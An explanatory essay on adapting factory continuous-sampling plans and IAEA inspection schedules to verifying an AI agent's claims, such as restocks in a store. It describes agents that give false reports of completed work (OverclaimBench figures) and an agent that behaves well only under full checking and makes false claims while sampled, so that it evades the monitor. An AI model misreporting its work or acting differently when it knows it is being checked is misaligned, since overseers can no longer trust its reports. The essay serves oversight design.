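Factories have long used rules that reduce checks after good results and increase them after bad ones. Hryniewicz, in *Acceptance sampling of discrete continuous processes*, traces the best-known one to a 1943 paper by Harold Dodge. It applies to products that come off a line one after another, and aims to keep the share of defective ones that leave the factory low. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) sets out the steps:

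1. The inspector checks every unit until a set number in a row, called the clearing number, are free of defects.
2. From then on, the inspector checks only a fraction of the units.
3. When a checked unit is defective, the inspector returns to checking every unit.

A store could treat each of its agent's claims as a unit. Let *i* be the clearing number, *f* the fraction checked afterward and *p* the share of claims that are false. If *p* stays constant, the long-run average is:

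share of claims checked = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)^*i*)

The table assumes a clearing number of 100, a fraction of 10%, and checks that find every false claim they examine.

| Claims that are false | Claims checked | False claims that go unchecked, as a share of all claims |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

The last column peaks at about 1.1% because agents worse than the one at the peak fail more checks, so fewer of their false claims go undetected. Quality engineers call this peak the average outgoing quality limit, and a store can use it to choose the plan without knowing how reliable its agent is.

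If 1% of claims are false, the agent takes about 173 claims on average to get through full checking, or about nine days at 20 claims a day. The sampling that follows lasts about 50 days on average before it catches a false claim. If 5% are false, full checking lasts about 3,360 claims, or more than five months. At that rate, a store should take the task away from the agent rather than keep checking every claim.

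Returning to full checking after every failure can waste effort when the failure was a fluke. A standard from ASTM (2021), a technical standards organization, includes a milder plan. According to ASTM's summary, full inspection resumes only if two defective units in the sample come too close together. Another version uses smaller clearing numbers for short production runs, which might suit an agent that places only a few orders a month.

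Claude Code's automated check already follows a similar pattern. After it blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve each action again. The user can then stop the task, although people did much worse than the automated check at spotting dangerous commands.

### How agents differ from a production line

Dodge assumed that the production process was in "statistical control". Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a constant probability of a defect, with each item's state independent of the others. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without that assumption, but the limit is different.

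An agent could make only true claims while the store checks everything and only false ones while it samples. Each cycle would then have 100 true claims followed by an average of 10 false ones, of which the store would catch only the last. On average, nine of every 110 claims would be false and unchecked, or 8.2%, compared with 1.1% under Dodge's assumption. An agent's behavior could change in this way without scheming, since models may act differently when they recognize a test. The store should therefore hide from the agent which claims it will check and whether it is checking all of them.

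**A new model** breaks the assumption that the agent's error rate is constant. OverclaimBench (Smyth et al.) found that 44% of runs by GPT-5.6-luna ended with a false claim of a complete review, compared with 28% for GPT-5.6-terra, from the same developer and generation. A store that switched from terra to luna after 299 clean checks could no longer rely on those checks. Changes to the agent's instructions or tools can also change the error rate.

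The software should record the model version with every claim and return to full checking when the version changes. Frequent changes can make it hard to build a good record. If the store checks five claims a day and the developer replaces the model every two months, the store completes only about 300 checks on each version before it has to start again. Staying on one version for longer would help, if the developer allows it.

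Checks on copies of the same agent are not independent when the copies share errors. Suppose a chain has 500 stores with the same agent, and on one day in a hundred a supplier sends a confirmation that every copy misreads. On an ordinary day, the chain could check 299 claims across its stores and find nothing. To have a 95% chance of seeing the problem, it would need to check on 299 different days.

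The stores should share their results, so that a false claim caught at one can return all of them to full checking. With a 10% random sample, an average of nine false claims get through before one is caught, however common they are. If each of the 500 stores runs its own plan, about 4,500 false claims get through before all of them return to full checking. If one failure anywhere triggers full checking everywhere, about nine get through, plus any that agents file before every store is notified.

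The plan also depends on inspectors noticing false claims. If 2% of an agent's claims are false, it has a 13% chance of passing 100 checks in a row by an inspector who catches every false claim. With an inspector who notices only 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers, the chance rises to 76%. A store worker would probably do better, because looking at a shelf is easier than judging a computer command. The ASTM standard nevertheless includes "checking inspection", in which someone tests the inspectors by sampling units that have already passed full inspection.

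### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets the time between checks by how soon an undetected loss of nuclear material could become dangerous. Its inspectors compare countries' records of the material with the material itself to detect whether anyone has diverted it to weapons. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) estimates how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb, and sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect a loss.

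| Material | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of these, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals apply to a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which that amount disappears at once, from protracted diversion, in which it disappears in small portions. A false restock resembles abrupt diversion, and theft resembles protracted diversion. Inspections during the year look for abrupt losses, while comparing all receipts, shipments and stock over a longer period can reveal slow ones.

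The agency also makes separate decisions about how often and how thoroughly to inspect. Inspectors might count every item but measure only enough of them to have a 50% chance of finding a gross defect. A store could similarly look for empty shelves every day and count the stock behind the front row once a month.

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argues that the goals are too loose. He considers the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal reasonable, since Los Alamos finished the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But the goal for that material is a month, so a country could finish the parts before an inspector noticed the loss. Even detection within 10 days would leave too little time for diplomatic pressure to work.

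His argument implies a simple limit for any schedule of checks:

longest safe interval = time until serious harm − time needed to respond

If a store has 10 days of baby formula left and a new delivery takes three, it must find a false restock within seven days to avoid running out. The battery stock lasts one day and a delivery takes three, so no interval between checks is short enough to prevent a shortage. The store has to confirm that delivery when it is due.

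People can exploit predictable inspections. Cochran quotes Marvin Miller's warning that the operator of an enrichment plant could produce undeclared uranium after inspectors finish their monthly visit. Inspections of the centrifuge halls therefore include an element of surprise. In a store, a worker who knows that someone counts the shelves every other Monday might skip restocks on Tuesday and catch up before the next count.

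Making checks somewhat unpredictable delays detection only slightly. With a check exactly every two days, a false record that arises at a random time goes undetected for 24 hours on average. If the store picks a random moment within each two-day period, the average rises to 28 hours. Completely random timing, with the same number of checks, would raise it to 48 hours because some gaps between checks would be very long.

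The IAEA also relaxes its goals for countries with a good record, but only after it has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Finding all the declared material in place isn't enough. By the same reasoning, before a store cuts back its checks on an agent, it should confirm that the reported restocks were real and also look for orders and payments that the agent never reported.

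Inspections can happen less often than planned. Cochran notes that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept the agency's inspections less frequent than its goals. FDD (2017), a Washington research institute, reports that in 2000 the agency fully met its timeliness goals at 85% of facilities with material that could be used directly in weapons. A store that plans a check every two days should record when each check happens, since skipping one leaves four days between checks.

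A regulator can also test a longer interval before adopting it everywhere. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020) reports that a US working group reviewed nuclear inspections done every two years and every three years, and that problems and violations did not increase with the longer interval. A chain could test a longer interval by randomly assigning some stores to it and keeping the rest on the shorter one, though it would need many stores to detect a rise in rare but expensive errors.
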